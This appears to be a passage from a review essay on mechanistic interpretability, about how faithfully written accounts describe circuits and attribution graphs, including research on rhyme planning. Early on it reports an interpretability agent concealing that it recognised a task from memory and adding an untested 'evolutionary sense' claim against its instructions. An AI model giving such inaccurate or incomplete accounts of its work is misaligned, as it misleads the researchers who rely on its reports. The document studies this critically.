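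A reader would have had trouble telling from the accounts that Opus 4.1 already knew the circuit. It never mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terminology. In one exception, the single-pass system called a head a "name mover", the term from the 2022 paper. Both systems still made mistakes on the circuit, even though Opus 4.1 could describe it almost completely from memory.

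On the box task, Opus 4.1 said every time that it didn't recognize the circuit, and it gave no head numbers. It then said that such a circuit would have to connect each object to its box, store the pairs, find the box named in the question and retrieve its object. The researchers found this broadly consistent with the published explanation.

Anyone could write the same outline by thinking about the task, because it lists what almost any solution has to do. It will be roughly right whenever a model solves the problem in the obvious way, but it will sound just as convincing when the model does something else. For example, a writer model might well write that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds digit by digit and carries the one, as children learn to do. That account would miss the two parallel pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found.

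Accounts of the Dallas prompt have the same weakness. Researchers have published the two-step explanation many times since March 2025, so a recent writer model may have learned it in training, and a model that had never seen it could easily guess it. Asking the writer model about the prompt before showing it the graph would show how much of the account it could write without the graph.

An account based mostly on experiments can also contain unsupported claims. The paper prints the agent's final description of head 9 in layer 9, which the 2022 paper identified as a name mover. The agent reports that the head attends to the person who isn't acting, usually with 70% to 95% of its attention, that removing its contribution lowers the probability of the right answer by 8 to 16 percentage points, and that it doesn't respond in this way to companies. In the same confident tone, the agent adds that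 this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", since human interactions tend to be reciprocal. None of its tools could have tested that, and it was instructed to avoid unsupported assumptions.

### How much did the agent rely on its experiments?

To separate memory from evidence, the researchers corrupted the results that Opus 4.1 received on the name task. For each experiment, they shuffled the numbers at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

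$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The results are real at $\alpha = 0$ and pure noise at $\alpha = 1$. For an attention head, shuffling keeps the attention weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens. The researchers tested $\alpha$ at 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1, with three random seeds. Accuracy hardly fell until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially for both the agent and the single pass.

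The flat part could mean that Opus 4.1 remembered the circuit and so didn't need the results. It could also mean that the real pattern was still visible through the noise. For example, suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the recipient's name, and 11 other tokens share the remaining 10%. The shuffled version will usually put the 90% on one of those other tokens.

| Noise level | Recipient's name | Token that got the 90% by chance | Each remaining token |
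|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 1% |

At 0.7, the false peak is more than twice as high as the real one. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak will land on different kinds of words while the real one stays on the recipient, so someone who compares ten prompts could still find the pattern. This shows only that the second reading is possible, because less concentrated results would be harder to recover and the agent might not compare prompts at all.

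The researchers conclude that memorization alone can't explain the results. The steep part of the curve supports this, because noise would have made no difference at any level if Opus 4.1 had written its descriptions entirely from memory. But Opus 4.1 may still rely on memory when the results don't clearly contradict what it remembers. A sharper test would give it one head's number with clean results from a different head. If it described the head that produced the results, it would be following the evidence rather than its memory.

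### When the human explanation is the weak one

So far, success has been measured by agreement with published explanations, which can also be wrong. A 2024 paper by Curt Tigges and others describes head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from the token just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 texts from a large general collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

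The original label could still be correct, because Tigges and others described what the head does in the name task, and a head can behave differently on other text. But "previous-token head" sounds like a general description of the head, and as one it is wrong more often than it is right. Scoring an agent by its agreement with the original label would also penalize it for reporting the inconsistency.

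The box task has a larger example. A 2024 paper by Nikhil Prakash and others, some of whom also worked on the 2026 preprint, labels 40 heads of LLaMA-7B "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. The preprint tests all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attend most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. The best does so in 90% of cases and the worst in 2%. For five of the heads, the logit lens usually gives the highest probability to an object from the wrong box.

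People also write accounts that are tidier than their evidence. Giving 40 heads one name makes a circuit much easier to explain, and Anthropic's public article on the Dallas prompt is easier to follow because it leaves out the shortcut. The phrase "systematic buildup" comes from the main text of Eidt and Feldhus's paper, not from Qwen's claims in the appendix.

Researchers can also build this preference into their agents. The instructions for the Opus 4.1 agent require a "unified hypothesis" that explains a component's role on most of the prompts. The agent is also told to address significant exceptions, but if it finds two unrelated behaviours, it still has to present one as the main function or invent a description broad enough for both.

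Since human labels are an unreliable standard, the preprint proposes a way to evaluate groups of attention heads without them. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately the weights that determine what it copies, and measure how much each swap changes the model's next-token predictions. The distance between the two heads is the average of these changes. A silhouette score can then measure how well a grouping keeps nearby heads together.

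On five of the six tasks (all but the year task), random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published human groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the single-pass groups between −0.09 and 0.02. Both systems beat random grouping on all five, though usually by less than people did. Individual runs varied a lot. On the acronym task, the best run of each system reached 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups.

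The swap test evaluates only how heads are grouped, so a group can score well even if its description is wrong. The published groups for the box task scored 0.17, far above the −0.24 for random groups, even though most of the "value fetchers" don't consistently match their description. Those heads may well belong together for some other reason.

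## How much of the computation do the accounts leave out?

An account is always shorter than the graph it describes, so it leaves something out. How much depends on what one counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 separate paths lead from the Dallas prompt to "Austin" and that their contributions to its score add together.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas to Austin | +0.30 |
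| Dallas directly to Austin | +0.22 |
| The word "capital" to "say a capital" to Austin | +0.18 |
| A feature that holds the answer back | −0.10 |
| Ten weak paths of 0.02 each | +0.20 |

The net effect is 0.30 + 0.22 + 0.18 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80. The *absolute effect*, which ignores the minus sign, is 1.00.

Suppose the software keeps the strongest paths until they hold 80% of the absolute effect. (Real pruning ranks nodes and edges, but whole paths make the arithmetic easier.) The first four paths add up to 0.80, so the software drops all ten weak paths. Each of these is negligible, but together they supply 0.20, which is a quarter of the net effect and more than the "capital" path supplies.

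The writer model receives the four remaining paths and describes some of them.

| The account describes | Sum of these paths | Share of absolute effect | Share of net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Texas path | 0.30 | 30% | 37.5% |
| The Texas path and the shortcut | 0.52 | 52% | 65% |
| All three supporting paths | 0.70 | 70% | 87.5% |
| All four paths | 0.60 | 80% | 75% |

In the last two rows, mentioning the suppressing path makes the account more complete but lowers its share of the net effect. Scoring accounts by how much of the output the named parts reproduce therefore favours accounts that leave out the parts that worked against the answer.

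### Four kinds of loss

An account may omit part of the computation because the graph never contained it, pruning removed it, grouping merged it with something else, or the writer model received it but didn't mention it. A better writer model can fix only the last of these.

Error nodes are the most obvious gap in the graph itself. If they contributed another 0.10 to "Austin" in the example, its score would be 0.90, and no account could trace more than 0.80 of that. The gap can be much larger. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware that finds passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. Lindsey and colleagues report in their August 2025 review that in many cases error nodes are too common for anyone to trace the important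 circuits.

Attribution graphs also leave out how attention patterns are computed, because they hold those patterns fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects its answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role, but much of the mechanism remains conjecture. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention nodes for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

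Graphs also show only active features by default, although the output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when a question is about a familiar person. An explanation of why it answers a question about Michael Jordan should mention that suppression, but the suppressed features aren't in the graph. To find them, the researchers compared prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

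The second kind of loss, from pruning, is spread over many small contributions, like the ten weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds and measured its *completeness*, which is roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

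Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, and another 181 nodes add 0.17 more. Hardly any of those 181 would merit its own sentence in an account. A stricter measure, the *replacement score*, counts only influence that runs from the input tokens to the output without passing through anything missing. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an earlier write-up of Birardi and Paulo's method, the grouped parts of two graphs about capitals average 0.83 on completeness but 0.53 on replacement. The same selection therefore leaves out about a sixth by the first measure and nearly half by the second.

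Grouping can lose information without dropping any features. If the example's "say a capital" feature and the suppressing feature end up in one group, the group contributes 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. A writer model given only that total will treat the group as a minor influence, although the two features account for 28% of the absolute effect. If the Texas path and the shortcut are grouped as "Texas geography", the group's contribution is large, at 0.52, but it doesn't show whether the model reasoned in two steps. Ameisen and colleagues try to group only features whose effects have the same sign, which prevents effects from canceling out but doesn't keep separate paths from being merged.

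The last source of loss is the writer model's own omissions. In the example, these are the largest loss if the account describes only the Texas path. Pruning removed 20% of the absolute effect, and the writer model left out another 50% that was in its input.

### Routes that don't form a sequence

An account such as "first the model identifies the state, then it recalls the capital" implies that the steps happened in that order and that the second depended on the first. When the model uses parallel routes, the claim about dependence is wrong, and often the claim about order is too.

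Haiku's parallel routes for addition are an example. On 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, and Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed to what 9 + 9 would give, while the tens digit survived because it came from elsewhere. (They warn against reading too much into the exact digits, since suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.)

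A suppressing route is also hard to fit into a "first, then" story, where every step helps bring about the ending. The writer has to interrupt the story to mention a route that worked against the output and was outweighed, and the story seems complete without it.

Backup routes are even harder to describe, because a graph of the normal run may not show their full effect. Suppose that removing the Texas path in the example strengthens the shortcut from 0.22 to 0.40. The score then falls from 0.80 to 0.68 instead of to 0.50. The extra 0.18 wasn't present in the original run, so even a writer model that described all 14 paths would have got the size of the drop wrong.

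*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures both suppression and redundancy. It looks for small circuits behind 16 predictions of a model built as a testbed for interpretability, using prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced, on average, 101% of the model's probability for the predicted word. The figure exceeds 100% when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the prediction on balance. In the Dallas example, an account that listed every path except the suppressing one would likewise score 112.5% (0.90 / 0.80).

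Removing the 20 neurons cut the probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16 cases. In some of the others, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the probability remained after the researchers removed that circuit. They take this as a sign of redundant pathways. In such a case, the circuit correctly explains one of at least two ways the model could have reached its answer.

Some informal evidence also suggests that parallel routes are typical of attribution graphs. Circuit-Motifs, a community project by Michael J. Kenney listed on Neuronpedia, counts small wiring patterns in graphs and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. In all 99 graphs Kenney examined, the pattern in which A affects C both directly and through B was more common than chance would predict. For example, "Dallas" affects "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Kenney traced six strong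 examples of the pattern in a Dallas graph, and one of them included a suppressing edge.

This is one person's unreviewed project, and a count of patterns doesn't show how much each route contributes to the effect. A graph could contain many such triangles even if their direct edges hardly matter. Still, a writer model that describes only the path from A to B to C will often leave out a direct edge from A to C.

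### Six heads and one sentence

Hardly any studies have measured both how much of a computation a circuit covers and what a language model then writes about it. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), a February preprint based on work for a master's thesis, is an exception. It studies attention heads in GPT-2 Small, not attribution graphs. The task is a familiar one, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale made 50 prompts from 25 pairs of names and two sentence templates, and GPT-2 got all of them right.

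Mahale first measured the *logit difference*, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.36 on the normal prompts and −3.53 on corrupted copies with the two names swapped. Mahale then restored one head at a time and recorded how much of the gap between those two numbers came back:

$$\text{Effect}_h = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

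The six heads with the largest effects became the circuit for every prompt. "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9.

| Role | Heads and their effects | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H9 (17.4%) and L9H6 (6.3%) | 23.7% |
| S-Inhibition heads | L8H10 (12.3%) and L7H3 (10.3%) | 22.6% |
| Backup name movers | L10H6 (8.9%) and L10H0 (6.2%) | 15.1% |
| All six | | 61.4% |

The roles come from the 2022 paper by Kevin Wang and others. Name movers copy the recipient's name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads keep them from copying the giver's name, John. The remaining 38.6% of the effect comes from other heads.

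Two further measures concern the circuit as a whole:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{h} \text{Contrib}_h}{LD_{\text{clean}}} \qquad\qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}}$$

The sum runs over the six heads, and $LD_{\text{ablated}}$ is the logit difference after removing them. Mahale reports a sufficiency of 100% and a comprehensiveness of 22%, and concludes that the heads are enough to produce the answer but that GPT-2 has backup mechanisms. F1 is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Mahale compares the circuit to six heads chosen by their attention patterns and to six random heads.

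| Heads | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

I would not build much on the 100%.

The six effects add up to 61.4%, and nothing in the formula obviously turns that into 100%. The discrepancy may arise because the contributions are in score units. The gap between the normal and corrupted prompts is 6.89, and 61.4% of that is 4.23, which is 126% of 3.36. A cap at 100% would then produce the reported figure and explain why it is identical on all 50 prompts. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so six random ones should carry about 4% of the effect, or 9% on this scale, and a cap can't raise that to 46.7%. The documentation for *glassbox-mech-interp*, a Python package for this kind of analysis, gives a sufficiency of 0.80 on the Mary and John prompt as a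 fast approximation and about 100% as the exact value, so part of the answer evidently depends on the method of calculation.

The comprehensiveness figures are more damaging. Removing six random heads hurt the answer more than removing the six that Mahale identified as most important. Mahale emphasizes that the circuit's F1 is 75% higher than the attention baseline's, but it is only 0.4 points higher than the F1 for random heads, and that lead comes entirely from the doubtful sufficiency score. With a sufficiency of 61.4%, the circuit's F1 would be 32.4%, below the 35.6% for random heads, though a corrected formula would presumably lower the random heads' score too.

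Backup mechanisms could explain why removing the circuit has so little effect, but not why removing random heads has a larger one. Some of the random heads may do general work that GPT-2 needs for any sentence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar result across six tasks and five models. When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

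Finer units may also give higher comprehensiveness. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for grammatical agreement with 18 neurons and one attention head. The circuit is 83% sufficient and 78% necessary, and the components outside it have little effect on agreement. This shows that removing a small circuit can disrupt most of the behaviour. It doesn't show what Mahale would have found with neurons, because the models, tasks and measures differ.

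Comprehensiveness also varied widely around Mahale's average, falling below 15% on 34% of the prompts and exceeding 25% on 36%. Another head, L10H10, was among the top contributors in 82% of the low-scoring cases, yet adding it to the circuit lowered F1 from 36.0% to 34.4%. Mahale interprets this as redundancy. But if sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have fallen from 22.0% to about 20.8%, so removing seven heads did slightly less damage than removing six. Removing a purely redundant head would have left the figure unchanged. L10H10 may have been pushing the model away from the right answer once the other six were gone, although a difference this small could also be noise.

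GPT-2's confidence had almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (r = 0.009). This doesn't support the idea that confident answers are easier to explain, though a test on 50 nearly identical prompts can't rule out a modest relationship.

### What the text was scored on

Mahale then generated explanations for 30 prompts in two ways, with a fixed template and with a language model given the names of the heads, their attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence. The preprint doesn't name this language model. The language model's explanations scored 99% for "quality", against 60% for the template's.

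The score is the average of five checks listed in the appendix: whether the text mentions specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted name, the recipient's name and the other person's name. (The main text has a slightly different list, which includes mentioning a mechanism and staying under 50 words.) None of these checks tests whether the explanation is true. GPT-2 always predicted the recipient, so two of the checks are for the same name. The template got 60% because its sentences contained no percentages and only one of the names. The methods section includes a version of the template with a slot for the percentage. Filling that slot would have raised the score to 80%, and also adding "not John" would have raised it to 100%.

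A false sentence can also pass all five checks. For example, "L9H9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%, which makes GPT-2 less likely to say Mary" passes even though it gets the head's effect backwards.

In the published example, the model-written explanation of the prediction cites only L9H9, which gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%. That head accounts for 17.4% of the effect. The template's explanation for the same prompt cites L9H9 and L9H6, which together account for 23.7%, so it covers more of the circuit despite its lower quality score. Neither explanation mentions the S-Inhibition heads, which account for 22.6% and are the reason the name movers attend to Mary rather than John.

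| Stage | Share of the measured effect |
|---|---|
| All heads | 100% |
| The six-head circuit | 61.4% |
| The two heads in the template's sentence | 23.7% |
| The one head in the model-written sentence | 17.4% |

Choosing six heads lost 38.6% of the effect, and writing the sentence lost another 44.0%. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are for the six heads together, so they don't apply to a sentence that cites one head. Mahale acknowledges other limits, including the single task, the single small model and the lack of tests with human readers.

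### How small can a circuit for one prompt be?

Six heads may be too few. In *Query Circuits* (ICML 2026), Wu and Barez (2025) ask how many connections a model needs to answer one particular question. They use connections between attention heads and MLP layers in the original model, without a transcoder, so their circuits have no error nodes.

Their measure compares the circuit's performance with the full model's, relative to what the model achieves on a corrupted version of the question:

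$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

For multiple-choice questions, $L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Suppose the model scores 0.70 on the question and 0.20 on the corrupted version, a difference of 0.50. A circuit that scores 0.50 is 0.20 below the model, so its NDF is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. A circuit that scores 0.90 also gets 0.6, because it is 0.20 above the model. An older measure would give the second circuit 140%, so a circuit could score higher by leaving out the parts that suppress the answer.

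On questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, circuits with 5,000 (1.3%) of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average NDF of 0.6. The standard method of ranking connections by their individual effects needed about 200,000 (51.7%) to do as well. On astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 just to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez say this is partly because the effects of single connections don't add up when several change at once. The sums in the Dallas example are therefore a simplification, and a writer model that ranks connections one by one may choose the wrong ones.

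Wu and Barez found the smaller circuits by ranking the connections on the original question and on nine paraphrases, building a circuit from each ranking, and keeping whichever scored best on the original question. They report that same score, so choosing the best of ten somewhat inflates the 0.6. A separate experiment on gender bias suggests that the score measures something real. In 32 sentences, removing the gender-related features found in the best circuit reduced GPT-2 Small's bias by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuit. But the original bias was 0.542, so the features found through even the best circuits account for only about an eighth of it.

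The search also produced many different circuits for the same answer. For one sentence about names, Wu and Barez compared circuits of 500 connections derived from the sentence, from its paraphrases and from the task in general. Only 66 connections appeared in every circuit. Wu and Barez reasonably see these as a shared core, but the other 87% of each circuit varied. Accounts based on two of these circuits could name quite different connections.

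On a single question, 1.3% of the model can recover much of its behaviour, so a short written account may be possible in principle. But that 1.3% still contains 5,000 connections and misses 40% of the behaviour on this measure, while a paragraph can describe perhaps ten connections.

### When does leaving something out become misleading?

An account has to leave things out to be useful. Describing all 14 paths in the Dallas example would only restate the graph in prose, and people read accounts so that they don't have to read the graph. Similarly, a fire investigator names the faulty wire as the cause, although the fire also needed oxygen. Ameisen and colleagues defend their diagrams in similar terms, calling them simplified stories and pointing out that a mechanism can be worth knowing about even if the model could work without it. By that standard, an account that covers 30% of the effect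 may be exactly right. If someone asks whether the model worked out the state, the Texas path is enough to answer the question.

This is a good defence of selective accounts, but it depends on the reader knowing what the account selects for. An omission misleads when it makes the reader expect something false. Most people who read "Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin" would expect the model to stop saying "Austin" if the Texas path were removed. In the example, the score falls only from 0.80 to 0.50. If the next-best answer scores 0.40, the model still says "Austin". Adding that the Texas path supplies a little over a third of the net effect could have prevented this mistake.

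A path's size is a poor guide to whether an account can safely omit it. If the −0.10 in the example came from a feature for harmful requests, a safety reviewer would want to know about it more than any of the stronger paths, because it would show that the model had detected a problem and answered anyway. In the chocolate soup case, suppressing the grader-bias features changed the answer even though they had only a weak path to it.

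An account can usually omit weak paths if they are unrelated. But suppose all ten weak paths start from the word "Fact" at the beginning of the prompt. That word then contributes 0.20, more than the word "capital" does, and the account doesn't mention it. Pruning in practice reduces this risk because it adds up a node's influence over all its paths, so "Fact" would rank higher than any single path. The features between "Fact" and the answer could still be pruned one by one. Grouping paths by their origin before pruning would keep those features visible.

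Mahale recommends that systems report comprehensiveness alongside their explanations. Mahale's own results show that the score also needs a baseline, since six random heads got 28.8%, and without that comparison 22% would look like a modest success.

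## How can an account be tested against the model it describes?

Comprehensiveness is a score for a whole circuit, so each sentence of an account needs its own test, chosen to suit the kind of claim. The sentence "The model gets Texas from Dallas, and Texas leads it to Austin", written about the Dallas prompt, makes or invites all five kinds of claim. The last column below uses the three-node example, in which "Austin" scores 7, with 6 coming through "Texas" and 1 directly from "Dallas".

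| Claim | Test | What the Dallas sentence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| What a node represents | Run new texts, including some meant to prove the label wrong | "Texas" is active on "Houston" and "the Lone Star State", but not on "Oklahoma" |
| That one node feeds another | Block the connection between them and measure the receiving node | "Texas" falls from 3 to 0 |
| That a path matters | Block that route alone and measure the output | "Austin" falls well below 7 (it falls to 1) |
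| That the named steps are the whole explanation | Remove everything the account doesn't name | "Austin" stays at 7 (it falls to 6) |
| That changing a step would change the output | Write down a prediction, then make the change | With California in place of Texas, the model says "Sacramento" |

The numbers support the claims about the edge and the path but not the claim about completeness, because the sentence doesn't mention that Dallas also contributes directly. Adding this would fix the sentence.

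In a graph with only three nodes, blocking the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" also blocks the path to "Austin". In a real graph, "Texas" feeds many other features, and blocking its input would disturb them all. *Path patching* avoids this by using two runs. Researchers first change "Dallas" and record the signal that "Texas" would then send to "Austin". They then run the original prompt and substitute only that signal, so any change in "Austin" must have come through that path.

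The prediction in the last row should include the strength of the change and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise an experimenter can keep increasing the strength until "Sacramento" appears.

All these tests have to use the target model itself. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, explains that an experiment on the replacement model is "by definition consistent with the graph", because the graph came from that model. The researchers therefore remove features from the original image generator and compare the measured effects with the predicted ones. Eidt and Feldhus's claim checker runs no such experiments, and Arora and colleagues steered their target models to test labels rather than sentences.

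### Does a model plan its rhymes?

Anthropic's 2025 account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes is a good test case because several groups have since checked it on other models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could *improvise* such a line, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or *plan* it, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads up to it.

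The graph suggested that Haiku was planning its rhyme, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token (the line break) before it had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They then suppressed both words and injected "green" at one position at a time, which had an effect only at the newline. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

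Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the full experiment, since both Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it early changed the words in between and made the later word disappear. No feature in Gemma's run met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where features for sounds and features for compulsion ("had to grab") both supported it. Gemma therefore seems to have improvised a rhyme that Haiku reaches by planning.

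Their circuit had to recover only 60% of Gemma's prediction, so it could have missed a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a September preprint, reports a test on the base version of Gemma-2-2B that needs neither a circuit nor a transcoder. The test uses pairs of poems that are identical up to the last line, except that their second-to-last lines end on different rhymes. Jacopin copied the model's entire internal state at the newline before the last line from one poem into the other, then let Gemma write that line. The copied state hardly ever changed the rhyme.

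Gemma-2-2B does plan sometimes, however. Nainani and colleagues also examined 60 programming tasks that it solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one task, Gemma had to write code that sorted records by their second value, and the code needed a "1" several tokens later to select that value. Suppressing features for "1" early on made Gemma close the bracket where it had previously written a comma, and the "1" never appeared.

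### Two conditions for planning

Whether a model plans also depends on what counts as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions. *Forward planning* requires the model to have a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. *Backward planning* requires the same representation to also cause the model to write words that prepare for the later one.

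The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a simple case, "Someone who handles financial records is", the article depends on the noun that follows it ("an accountant"). The 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Where a model had chosen the wrong article, amplifying those features fivefold made "an" more likely, while amplifying random features didn't help. The features for the planned noun thus influence the choice of article.

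The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another rhyme. The larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. This meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word, and had the steered model finish each. If the wording of the steered lines led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing them. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so there was little sign of backward planning.

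Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some of them also from the Qwen3 family, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in each of two rhymes, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme, and often the words before it. For example, Gemma-2-9B's continuation of one line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

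Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and had the model supply the last word of the second line again. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones. The researchers conclude that planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

The two tests measure different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, the model still had the first line and the steering was still on, so the influence of the rhyme may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their averages could also reflect subject matter, since lines that end in "light" and "night" tend to be about similar things. A line about light can easily end in "light" without a plan. In most of their models, steering also worked well only on the last word of the first line, which even an improvising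 model has to use to produce a rhyme. Their result is better evidence that second lines lead towards their rhymes than that the models chose a particular word in advance.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated what a model represents from what it uses. They trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the newline, and this worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. The other models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

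| Model | Change at the newline | Did the rhyme follow? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected features for one word | In 70% of cases, across 25 poems | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replaced the state at one layer | In up to 63% of lines | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-2-9B | Added an average difference between rhymes | Yes, though slightly less than at the last word | Maar and colleagues |
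| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Replaced the state at one layer | Almost never | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-2-2B | Replaced the state at every layer | In 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change | Jacopin |

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. Even so, model size alone can't explain the pattern, because the newline matters in a 9B Gemma model but not in a 70B Llama model.

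An account of Llama-3.1-70B could be right that the coming rhyme is represented at the newline but wrong that the model uses this representation to write the line. Evidence about what a node represents is enough to support the first claim, but the second requires an intervention. A writer model that learned the Haiku account in training might also repeat it for Gemma-2-2B, where both sets of experiments contradict it.

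### Why passing a test isn't proof

An intervention can have the predicted effect even when the account is wrong, because another explanation may predict the same effect. Jacopin repeated Anthropic's position test on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts stopped just before the rhyme. As in Haiku, steering worked at only one position, but that position was always the last token of the prompt or the one before it, never the newline. Injecting "around" just before the model chooses a word should produce "around" whether or not the model plans.

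Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, so the position mostly reflects where any intervention has the most effect. The size of the effect depended more on the feature. In Gemma-2-2B, the chosen feature raised the probability of its word to 48%, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.001%.

To separate the two explanations, Jacopin then steered at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. In Gemma-2-2B, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, but the poem's original rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out". Counting every line that contained "around" would have made the steering look almost perfectly successful. These features came from a search for the words they promote, because no software could build attribution graphs for these transcoders, and the search may have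 missed features that carry a plan. The whole-state replacement avoids that problem, but Jacopin could run it only on Gemma-2-2B.

Hanna and Ameisen faced a similar ambiguity with "accountant". Its features might promote "an" directly or through separate "say a/an" features. Both accounts fit the same output, but testing the path can decide between them. Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, so only the direct effect remained. It was much weaker than the total effect, which suggests that much of the influence passes through the "say a/an" features.

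Strong steering can also push a model into states that it never reaches in normal use. In one programming task, Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature so strongly that Gemma wrote a stream of "the" instead of code. The supposedly planned word disappeared, as the planning account predicts, but so did the rest of the code. They label such cases "can't say". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effects of interventions and that the interventions produce states for which the model has been trained. Multiplying a feature by seven probably fails the second condition in most models.

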